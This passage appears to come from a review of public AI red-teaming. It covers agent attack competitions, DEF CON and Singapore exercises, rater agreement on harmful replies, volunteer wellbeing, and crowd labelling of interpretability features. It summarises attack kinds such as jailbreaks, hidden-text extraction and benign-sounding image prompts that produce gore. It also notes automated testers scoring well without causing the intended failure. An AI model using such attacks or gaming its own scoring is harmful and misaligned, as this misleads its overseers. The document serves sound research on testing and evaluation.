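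An attempt passed the second test if its score on every criterion exceeded 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. Taken literally, the rule excludes a score of exactly 7, which their example scoring guides describe as a success. Moving the threshold by one point could therefore change the number of successes, perhaps by a lot. The organisers could have chosen it properly by asking several people to judge a random sample of replies and comparing their verdicts with the scores.

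The team removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts submitted against the same model in the same scenario. This catches only exact copies, because changing a single character produces a new fingerprint. A later search for similar texts found a group of 63 successful submissions from one person that differed only slightly. They worked in 21 scenarios, so they have some value, but they are closer to one discovery than to 63.

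Each attempt also ran only once. When the team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, many failed against the model they had originally worked on. For the more robust models, at least half succeeded again. One successful attack proves that a model can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes several runs of the same attempt, which the 2024 DEF CON panel required.

The competitions published far more successes than either DEF CON event, but only for harms that the organisers had defined in advance. A participant could not have won a prize for noticing, for example, that the documentation did not cover legal advice. The automated judges also added work, because somebody had to write detailed success criteria for every scenario before the contest began.

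### A few people do most of the work

In the 2026 competition, the top 50 participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes. Participation was even more concentrated in Space Warps, where 1% of volunteers made 90% of the contribution.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 (43%) solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all of them. The rules credited each participant with at most 11 solutions, which kept the best participants from dominating the total as they did in the agent competition.

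Organisers could reduce the influence of a few people's habits on the results by limiting how many similar successes earn credit, or by paying more for the first success in a neglected scenario. They should also publish how many people found each type of failure, because ten successes by ten people are better evidence of a widespread weakness than ten by one person.

An open event can also serve as a selection test. In late 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot exercise open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled and that the organisers chose testers for a second event from the 30 highest scorers. The bird survey in Salt Lake City also selected people by their performance on the task.

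### What a success rate means

The events' success rates depend heavily on what the organisers count.

| Event | Accepted, as a share of submissions | Accepted, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 42% of 6,384 | 15% of 17,469 conversations |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Not comparable | 3.4% of about 1.8 million |
| Agent competition, 2026 | 13% of 67,634 | 3.2% of 271,588 |

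The 2025 competition also reported an average success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the figure in the table. This rate divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, and a session can presumably contain many attempts. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who compared 12.7% with the 3.2% from 2026 would wrongly conclude that agents had become much safer.

Even with a consistent definition, participants' choice of targets can distort comparisons between models. Two equally secure models might each fail in 10% of attempts at an easy scenario and 1% of attempts at a hard one. If the easy scenario accounts for 80% of attempts on the first model but only 20% on the second, their overall failure rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%. The first model would look about three times as vulnerable only because of the participants' choices.

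Participants in the 2026 competition could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked. Dziemian and colleagues reduced the resulting bias by hiding the models' names and randomising which one appeared first. Most models attracted 130 to 160 people, and the number of people didn't clearly predict the success rate. But participants may still have spent different amounts of effort on each model or tried different scenarios, and those who tried one model may have been more skilled than those who tried another.

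Running the same 2,679 attacks against every model that could handle them gave a better comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, was again the most robust, failing in 2.5% of cases. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest success rate, at 8.5%. In the rerun it failed in 45% of cases, but two other models failed more often. Opus's robustness therefore seems to be real, while some of Gemini's apparent weakness probably came from how people chose their targets.

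The rerun is also biased, because most of the attacks came from contests against weaker models. None of these rates estimates how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure, because participants were trying to cause failures. In the agent competition, they could also see the conversation in advance, which a real attacker usually couldn't. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since an attacker may need only one success.

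### Coverage and the Singapore exercise

In red-teaming, the range of failures people look for may matter more than the success rate. At DEF CON 2023, the challenge to reveal a credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations. The challenge to show a model treating majority and minority groups inconsistently attracted 191, and the challenge on misinformation about citizens' rights attracted 275. These differences reflect hackers' preferences as well as the organisers' needs. In 2024, too, the vast majority of reports were about getting past the content filter, although the model card contained many other claims.

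One way to measure coverage is to count the scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. In 2026, participants succeeded in all 37 of the main scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 against Claude Opus 4.5. One person repeating a trick affects this count less than it affects a success rate. However, the count covers only scenarios on the organisers' list, and a scenario may have no successes because few people tried it.

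Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried to improve coverage by choosing participants for their knowledge of different cultures. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which participants looked for biased replies in everyday use. The first participants were 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, followed by 308 online participants from seven countries.

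| Group | Replies flagged as biased | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts, in person | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online participants | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

The similar acceptance rates are encouraging for anyone who wants to use a wider crowd. They don't prove that the online participants were as good as the experts, because the two groups worked under different conditions and the online exercise added a language. The experts also produced far more per person in half a day than the online participants did in 12 days.

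The experts helped decide what to look for before testing began. Indian participants wanted to test for bias about caste, South Koreans for bias about physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants for bias against the young, since their society tends to respect age. A list written in the United States might easily have left these out. The organisers then wrote a guide to what counted as harmful and trained annotators to apply it. For the in-person event, each country had one annotator for its own language. This gave the project local knowledge but little protection against one person's mistakes.

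The scoring also influenced the data. IMDA wanted short examples for future tests, so an accepted result earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, and one point if it took three. Participants also earned bonuses for covering more categories and for finding unique examples. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the experts' successes took a single prompt. This shows that bias was often easy to find, but the scoring also encouraged participants to look for short successes and avoid longer conversations.

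Of the successful attempts, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% were in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result. Without the number of attempts in each language, the figures can't show how much weaker the safeguards were.

For its second exercise, in January 2026, IMDA chose a harm that was easier to check. More than 80 invited experts from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from simulated applications, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). Each person had a different piece of hidden text, so participants couldn't share answers and nobody had to judge whether an attempt had worked. Everyone solved at least one challenge in English and one in their regional language, but only six people solved every challenge. This design shows very reliably whether hidden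 text leaked, but it can't detect the cultural biases that the first exercise looked for.

### People compared with automated testers

There is less reason to recruit volunteers if software can find the same failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of how well defences withstand determined attackers, comes closest to a controlled comparison. It gave a crowd competing for prizes and an automated search the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each.

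The crowd had a large advantage because up to several hundred people attempted a scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. A fairer test would run the search many times and give each person a fixed number of tries.

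*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) appears to support the opposite conclusion. Across 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, it found a success rate of 69.5% for automated attempts and 47.6% for manual ones. But participants chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% of attempts were automated. Those who automated may have been more skilled, or may have done so only on challenges suited to automation. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about the methods themselves than a comparison on shared scenarios.

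The results suggest that a large crowd finds things a single automated search misses, but a typical individual may not beat the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. Like prize-seekers, automated testers sometimes find ways to score well without causing the intended failure.

Volunteers may therefore be most valuable for deciding what to test. CSET points out that automation tools can repeat a prompt many times but can't determine which kinds of failure to look for. A project could combine the two: a volunteer would report a suspicious reply, and software would then repeat and vary the request to find out whether the problem was systematic, sparing volunteers the work that many DEF CON participants found hardest.

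### What the public cannot safely test

Some failures are too dangerous to test for at an open event. To confirm that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, someone has to obtain the instructions and an expert has to check them. More accurate submissions are also more dangerous to store and share. The final report on DEF CON 2023 acknowledges that some testing has to be done in private for security reasons.

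Participants may submit dangerous material even if organisers leave such topics off the list. Shea-Blymyer's first submission at DEF CON 2024 concerned a biological attack, although the organisers had not specifically asked for one. An open project needs a rule for stopping work and reporting dangerous material privately, and staff who know how to handle it.

Harmless substitutes for dangerous information can help public events test whether a model will reveal something it should keep secret. The credit card number at DEF CON 2023 and the hidden text in Singapore served this purpose and were useless to anybody outside those events. A substitute can't show whether a model knows how to make a weapon, so specialists in secure settings would still have to test that.

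Publishing the results is also risky, so Dziemian and colleagues publicly released only 95 attacks, which had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave the full dataset only to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Restricting access is sensible, but it makes the data harder for outsiders to check, and volunteers may be less willing to contribute to a dataset they can't see.

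### Is it security theatre?

Critics doubt that events like these make anyone safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a display of safety that has little effect. The paper notes that a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. Critics worry that the term can describe almost any structured search for flaws, so a company can announce that it has done red-teaming without saying who looked, what they looked for, or what it changed afterwards.

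Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped organise public events, agree that red-teaming is not a complete solution, but argue that public exercises address two weaknesses of testing inside companies. A company's testers may be too similar to one another and too attached to the company's definitions of harm, and standard lists of risks may be too general to apply in a particular country. The Singapore exercise supports both points, since its participants came up with categories, such as caste, that a general list could miss.

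The reply is less convincing about whether anyone acts on the findings. The best evidence comes from DEF CON 2024, where the developer rewrote its model card during the event and received examples of jailbreaks it hadn't accounted for. But that developer had agreed to take part and was unusually open, and a public event can't make a less willing company fix anything.

Some organisers have aims besides collecting data. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public participation as a way to make people more aware of how AI systems fail and to put communities' concerns first. An event could do both well even if most of its submissions were unusable. A project that wants research data has to define what counts as a finding, choose who will check it, and get a promise from someone to respond, all before it opens.

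## Studies of agreement on what counts as harmful

After a red-teaming exercise, people have to decide which of the model's replies were harmful, and they often disagree. The judges at DEF CON 2024, for instance, struggled with replies whose harm depended on the user's culture or intentions. Several research teams have measured this disagreement, and some have studied its causes.

### An early measurement

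*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large collections of red-team data. Anthropic paid 324 American online workers to "make the AI behave badly", and roughly 50 of them made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. Workers rated the success of each of their own attempts from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective.

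The team then had three other people review each of 1,000 transcripts. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was only 0.32 on the five-point scale. This version of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4, so some of the disagreement was trivial. When the team counted 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. It was 0.55 among the reviewers alone.

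Workers reported success in about 35% of attempts across the whole dataset. If the same share applied to the reviewed transcripts, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two people gave the same verdict on about 77% of them, compared with about 55% expected by chance.

That is a problem for anyone using the full dataset, because most of its attacks were rated for success only by the attacker. Attackers knew what they were trying to achieve and may have been too quick to believe they had succeeded. Some may also have lacked the knowledge to judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether a worker who asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would recognise a correct answer.

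### Mistakes and real differences

Raters may disagree because some of them make errors, such as a misreading or a wrong click, which voting mostly removes. They may also disagree because their values or experiences differ. Suppose a chatbot writes that women from a certain country make wonderful cleaners. Many readers may see a clumsy compliment, but a doctor from that country whose patients keep mistaking her for a cleaner will probably see an insult. A vote then measures what most raters think, which may not be what the researchers wanted to know.

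Kappa can't distinguish the two, but the pattern of disagreement can help. Someone who pressed the wrong button will probably answer differently next time, whereas the doctor will object to similar replies again, and others with the same experience may agree with her. Vague instructions make the two harder to tell apart, because people who interpret a rule differently will also disagree consistently.

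### Asking the people concerned

Researchers at Google designed a red-teaming method called STAR partly to study these differences. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, report that 225 paid testers produced 8,360 dialogues with a chatbot. Instead of letting testers attack whatever they liked, a program gave them instructions with up to five parts:

1. a rule to make the chatbot break, such as its ban on hate speech
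2. how aggressive to be
3. a use to imitate, such as searching for information
4. a reminder to choose a topic before starting
5. for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

The program chose these values at random, which spread the attacks fairly evenly across most groups. Random assignment is a good way to avoid the uneven coverage at DEF CON, where participants picked their own targets.

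Two people then rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote down their reasons. If the attack targeted a group, the raters normally belonged to it. Medical professionals rated medical dialogues, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person rated the dialogue after reading it and both sets of reasons, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

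To test whether matching mattered, the team also gave some dialogues to raters from outside the targeted group.

| Rule | Group members who said the chatbot broke it | Outsiders who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference for hate speech was statistically significant, but the one for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The paper gives two combined figures for outsiders, 39% in a table and 30% in the text. Neither is consistent with the 41% for each rule, so the separate figures are probably more reliable. Only 17% of these dialogues had raters of both kinds, so part of the gap may come from differences between the dialogues.

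The written reasons were more informative. Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Using only outsiders would therefore miss certain kinds of harm, and using only group members might too.

Even with structured instructions and matched raters, agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no judgements. Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the rules. Raters weren't sure whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, or whether the chatbot was to blame if a tester had tricked it. Organisers can easily find such questions by asking raters for their reasons, and can settle them by rewriting the instructions.

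### Volunteers and professional raters

Adversarial Nibbler is a competition to find innocent-sounding prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, "sleeping horse in ketchup" can produce what looks like a dead horse in blood. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*). The participants were volunteers, but the organisers aimed their publicity at academics and offered a leaderboard and a chance to publish.

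Five paid raters, from a pool of 14 with training in safety work, judged each submission. Raters averaged 92% accuracy on gold items for images and 82% for prompts. Quaye and colleagues don't give a kappa, but they report how many raters marked each type of harm. The last column below shows the number of images marked by at least three raters divided by the number marked by at least one.

| Type of harm | Marked by submitter | At least one rater | At least three raters | Share reaching a majority |
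|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | 821 | 828 | 769 | 93% |
| Violent imagery | 322 | 386 | 214 | 55% |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 | 3% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The raters agreed very well about sexual imagery but hardly at all about stereotypes. Submitters had marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority vote of the raters would keep that label on only three.

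Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. This is plausible, especially if the raters were much less diverse than the participants, as the researchers think. But the participants were competing to find harmful images, so they may have been too ready to see harm, and the counts alone don't show which group was right.

Another result suggests that submitters and raters sometimes interpreted the questions differently. Submitters said that 86 images targeted people because of their body type, while a majority of raters said so of 1,351 images, or 89% of all submissions. It is unlikely that so many images attacked someone's body type. The raters may have marked any characteristic they could see in the picture. If so, clearer wording would remove most of the disagreement.

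The first round of the Adversarial Nibbler challenge attracted almost nobody from Africa. For the second, the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria and ran online sessions. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, report that 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and that the round produced about 3,000 examples. Some prompts used local words that an English filter might miss, such as "damu", Swahili for blood.

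Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft and the picture might frighten children. Raters elsewhere would probably call it harmless, and they would be right for users there, so the correct rating depends on who will see the picture. Aroyo and Smith-Loud give no agreement figures for this round, so it's unclear how many people from the same area would have shared the concern.

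A later project shows that this kind of recruitment can grow. According to *Going PLACES* (2026), 524 people in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states submitted 26,139 pairs through an interface modelled on Nibbler's.

### How a vote can erase a consistent judgement

Suppose five people judge 1,000 chatbot replies, 40 of which contain a backhanded compliment about a small religious community. The one rater who belongs to that community marks all 40 as harmful, and the other four mark none. In a second project, none of the replies are harmful, but each of the five raters marks a different eight as harmful by accident.

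| | One rater objects consistently | Five raters make random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with one "harmful" vote out of five | 40 | 40 |
| Replies a majority calls harmful | 0 | 0 |
| "Harmful" votes by each rater | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |

Majority voting works perfectly in the second project, but in the first it discards everything the community member noticed. Publishing the vote totals wouldn't help readers tell the projects apart, because the totals are identical. Readers would need a record of who cast each vote.

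Even with that record, the lone rater may have misunderstood the rule. The organisers could ask several other members of the community to judge the same 40 replies without seeing her answers. If they agree with her, she has found something the other four raters couldn't see. Otherwise, her view may be unusual even within the community.

More sophisticated methods can make the problem worse. Dawid and Skene's method would probably treat her 40 disagreements with everyone else as false alarms. Adding raters at random doesn't help either. If 20% of a large crowd belong to the community, and only they object, a random panel of five has a 5.8% chance of calling such a reply harmful by majority vote. For a panel of 25, the chance is about 0.04%.

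### One verdict or all of them

Some uses of red-team data require a single verdict on each attempt. Calculating a success rate requires a yes or no, and a developer has to decide whether to train the model to avoid a reply. Weidinger and colleagues used a third rater for this reason, arguing that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations.

Nibbler's organisers, by contrast, promise in their design paper, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), to release each rater's verdict without setting a definitive standard of safety. Researchers can then choose how many raters must flag an image for it to count as harmful. For stereotypes, requiring one rater gives 150 images, requiring two gives 22, and requiring three gives 3. But a company could also choose whichever threshold made its model look safest.

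A handful of votes is also a poor measure of how divided opinion is. The chance that exactly one of five raters objects is 20% if 5% of people would object, and 16% if half would. To show whether objections come from a particular group, organisers have to publish some information about the raters, which could identify people from small communities.

Organisers would probably do best to publish both the verdict, with the rule that produced it, and the individual votes under anonymous codes. They could include information about voters' groups only where those groups are large. This would be excessive for a simple factual question, such as whether a reply contains a street address. It matters most for stereotypes and other judgements that depend on the reader.

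Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. People who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm, although one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Others were unsure whether song lyrics infringed copyright, whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful when laws differ between countries, or whether bomb instructions that wouldn't work were harmful.

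Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people and found that they often failed to ask whom a reply might harm. Only eight used human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Many relied on model judges because they had too many replies to read; one had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

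The sample was small and mostly academic, so companies may work differently. But if many datasets use the same definition and many teams use similar model judges, their results could agree closely because of shared errors, without providing independent evidence.

### Volunteers working in five languages

The RedVox dataset comes closer to what a volunteer project might produce. For *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 unpaid researchers from seven European institutions to record harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The volunteers adapted written examples from existing datasets instead of inventing their own, which spared them some of the unpleasant work and kept the material comparable across languages.

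The team tested eight AI models that accept speech. Two people judged 50 of the models' replies in each language. Their agreement was 0.65 when they had to choose between safe, controversial and unsafe, and 0.78 when the researchers merged the last two categories. It was 0.95 on whether the reply was related to the request. A third person settled the disagreements.

These figures are much higher than those from 2022, but they are not evidence that people have become better at agreeing, because they were calculated with a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and gives much higher scores when nearly all the items belong to one category. In RedVox, raters considered only 3.6% of replies unrelated to the request. If two people agreed on 95% of a set of replies with that split, AC1 would be about 0.95, but kappa would be only about 0.28.

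Merging categories improved agreement both in RedVox and in the data from Ganguli and colleagues, just as volunteers in ecology did better when they made coarser distinctions. STAR is an exception, perhaps because Krippendorff's alpha can count near misses on a scale as partial agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no turns "probably broken" and "probably not broken" into complete disagreement.

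GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern when used as a judge. It scored 0.89 against the final human labels with two categories and 0.79 with three, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with sorting pronouns, a project should try a model first, especially when the replies are unpleasant to read.

### The strain on people who read harmful material

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers may also have to imagine themselves as harassers or traffickers, which can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. But there is little direct research on red-teamers, so nobody knows how common serious harm is among them.

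In an early survey, Ganguli and colleagues asked their reviewers to rate how the work made them feel, from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". This is reassuring, but it comes from only 49 responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped before answering. Gillespie and colleagues similarly note that if an event provides therapists and nobody uses them, that doesn't show that nobody needed them.

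In a questionnaire of RedVox's volunteers, 56% said that speaking harmful requests aloud made them feel more personally responsible than writing them, and another 23% said it probably did. About 62% were uncomfortable with releasing such recordings, and many worried that someone might recognise their voice.

Savoldi and colleagues asked volunteers separately for consent to take part and consent to publish, and only half agreed to publication. This reduced the dataset from 6,118 entries to 3,414, but the models' rankings stayed almost the same.

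Paid staff may have access to workplace support, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that volunteers get only what the organisers choose to provide. At a minimum, organisers owe them a specific warning about the material, a free choice of topics, a way to skip items or leave, and someone to contact if they become distressed. The 2022 project let reviewers preview each transcript and skip it. RedVox encouraged short sessions and limited the number of items per person.

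Organisers should also avoid pushing people to do too much. Ganguli and colleagues paid reviewers by the hour because quotas can add to stress. Leaderboards that reward volume could put similar pressure on volunteers. One Nibbler participant tried about 7,161 prompts. A daily limit would protect people like this and make the data more varied.

Nibbler's organisers thought it would be unethical to require participants to check one another's images, so they gave this work to professionals with specialised support. This is a problem for a volunteer project because the evidence on volunteers is strongest for judging other people's material. The objection is weaker if the checking is optional and the material is mild. Volunteers could judge whether a chatbot leaked an address or flattered a user, while paid staff handled violent and sexual material.

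Matching raters to the groups concerned means showing hate speech to the people it targets. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. These raters most need the freedom to skip items, but if the people a reply hurts most tend to skip it, the remaining votes will understate its harm. Organisers should therefore record how often people skip each item and treat frequent skipping as a possible sign of harm.

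Contact with others doing the same work can also help, according to research on content moderators. The 2022 project gave its reviewers a shared chat channel for this purpose. A project that needs independent votes could let volunteers talk at any time about how they are coping, but ask them not to discuss particular replies until voting on those replies has closed.

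## Experiments with crowd-made and crowd-tested feature labels

Feature labels are easier to check than judgments about whether a reply is harmful. A computer can measure what activates a feature, but people can check a harm judgment against little except other people's judgments. Volunteers, paid workers and experts have all written or tested feature labels, so there is some direct evidence of how well people do this.

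### A game about neurons

In the summer of 2023, Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, a website about the neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. It soon became a game in which players saw passages where certain words activated a neuron, worked out what the words had in common, and wrote a short explanation. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than those written by GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time.

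The players were unpaid and needed no technical knowledge. But Lin advertised the game on forums about AI safety, and some of the first people to try it were interpretability researchers. The crowd probably had more expertise than ordinary volunteers but less than a group of professionals.

The site scored explanations with a method from OpenAI called simulation:

1. A language model reads the explanation, without seeing how the neuron really behaved.
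2. It goes through a set of passages and predicts how strongly each word will activate the neuron.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Each score cost about 24 cents. Lin paid for them himself at first, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later to ten.

Lin knew that the scoring could favour an explanation that was too broad. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and responds to "cat" only after a colour. Its 20 strongest passages, of ten words each, contain phrases such as "blue cat" and "white cat". If a player writes "the word 'cat'", the scoring model marks all 20 cats and nothing else, which gives a correlation of 1. The more accurate explanation, "'cat' after a colour", can't score higher, and it scores only 0.94 if the model misses the colour in two passages.

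Adding 20 passages in which "cat" follows some other word would reverse the order, giving the vague explanation 0.69 and the accurate one 0.95. Random passages wouldn't help much, because few of them mention a cat.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a similar example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall, meaning it covers most passages that activate the feature, but low precision, because it also covers many that don't. A label that mentions only "don't" has the opposite problem. Simulation gives more weight to recall than to precision, so it tends to give higher scores to labels that are too broad.

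Lin's possible remedy was a second part of the game, in which players checked one another's explanations and earned "bones" to spend in the shop. They had verified more than 2,000 explanations by the end of the trial period, but Lin had not yet found time to connect these checks to the scores.

### What beating GPT-4 means

An explanation beat GPT-4's if it helped a language model better predict the neuron's activity in the scoring passages, so a winning explanation wasn't necessarily more specific or closer to the truth. About half of the explanations won, so a typical player was roughly level with GPT-4 on this measure, a good result for people playing a free game.

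The design probably helped the players. In the early version, they saw existing explanations before writing their own, so they could improve on one. They could also skip neurons that made no sense to them.

On the other hand, counting explanations may understate the crowd's value, because a project needs only the best explanation of each neuron. If three players and GPT-4 each write one explanation and are all equally good, the best of the four will come from a player three times out of four. Lin's figure doesn't measure how often the crowd's best explanation beat GPT-4's.

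Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and early players asked for a way to report this. No short explanation of such a neuron can score well. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual scoring methods make it hard to separate the quality of a label from how interpretable the feature is. Comparing two explanations of the same neuron, as Lin did, largely avoids this problem.

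Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question and he wanted the site to help more researchers. He doesn't blame the quality of the explanations. The game would probably have produced too few explanations anyway. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million, so the players' 10,000 would have been about 0.02% of them.

Automated interpretation was also cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost $1,300. The players were unpaid, but scoring one of their explanations had cost as much as interpreting about 280 features by machine at that rate.

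### Testing labels on more than the strongest activations

If machines write the labels, people may be more useful for testing them. Oikarinen and colleagues had paid Mechanical Turk workers test such labels for neurons in image-recognition models, so their results are less direct evidence about volunteers or language models.

In earlier studies of this kind, workers saw the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and said whether the label matched. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this measures only recall. Suppose a collection includes 5,000 pictures of dogs, of which 50 show Dalmatians, and a neuron responds only to Dalmatians. The pictures that activate it most strongly all show dogs, so workers would accept the label "dog", even though 99% of the dog pictures leave the neuron inactive. Workers also don't see the pictures that activate a neuron weakly, so they would accept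 the label "Dalmatian" for a neuron that responds strongly to Dalmatians and weakly to zebras.

They therefore measured the correlation between the label and the neuron's activity across the whole collection:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on picture $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that picture shows what the label names and 0 if it doesn't. The means and standard deviations are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the Dalmatian neuron is simply on or off, "Dalmatian" scores 1 and "dog" scores about 0.09.

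A computer can calculate the activations, but people have to supply $c_i$. Workers earned 5 cents for marking 15 pictures, and the website charged a 1-cent fee on top. At that price, having three workers mark all 50,000 pictures for a single label would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but nearly useless for rare things. For example, a sample of 180 pictures would contain no Dalmatians about 84% of the time.

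The team solved this by choosing informative pictures. They used SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well a picture matches a phrase, to roughly estimate $c_i$ for every picture. They then mostly selected pictures that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP rated as a match. To correct the bias this creates, they multiplied each result by $p/q$, where $p$ is the picture's chance of selection in a random draw and $q$ is its actual chance. For example, a picture that was 100 times as likely to be selected counts for a hundredth as much.

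They also combined the workers' answers with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote, using SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. Suppose two workers say that a picture shows a Dalmatian and one says it doesn't, and workers err 23% of the time. A majority vote would count the Dalmatian as present. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 97% if SigLIP's estimate was 90%, but only 15% if its estimate was 5%.

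The savings shrank between the first version of this work, in 2025, and the final one, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Reduction from choosing informative pictures | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Reduction from combining ratings with Bayes' rule | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Pictures per label, and workers per picture | 90 and 2 | 180 and 3 |
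| Estimated cost without the two methods | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of the study | $720 | $2,160 |

The 13% error rate came from five neurons with clear-cut labels such as "lizard", and the 23% rate came from ten neurons with twice as many pictures per neuron. The higher rate is probably the better guide, so the earlier examples based on 13% are somewhat optimistic. If workers err independently 23% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 13% of the time, which is the error rate first estimated for a single worker.

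Haste probably caused some of the errors. The researchers estimated that a task took about 15 seconds, or one second per picture. In the ten-neuron test, the workers' kappa was about 0.40. Three of the researchers rated some of the same material and reached 0.77. They knew the subject better than the workers, so greater care may not fully explain the gap, but the result suggests that the pictures didn't cause most of the workers' disagreement. Unpaid volunteers have no reason to rush and might do better, though the researchers didn't test this.

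### Which labels won

The main study compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two models. The table gives each method's average correlation, first with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities and then with the same starting probability for every picture.

| Labelling method | With SigLIP's guesses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
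| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations, which picks concepts from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activity, scored highest. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write free descriptions, did no better than the simpler methods. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and their labels vary in quality. All the average scores were low, although a few neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

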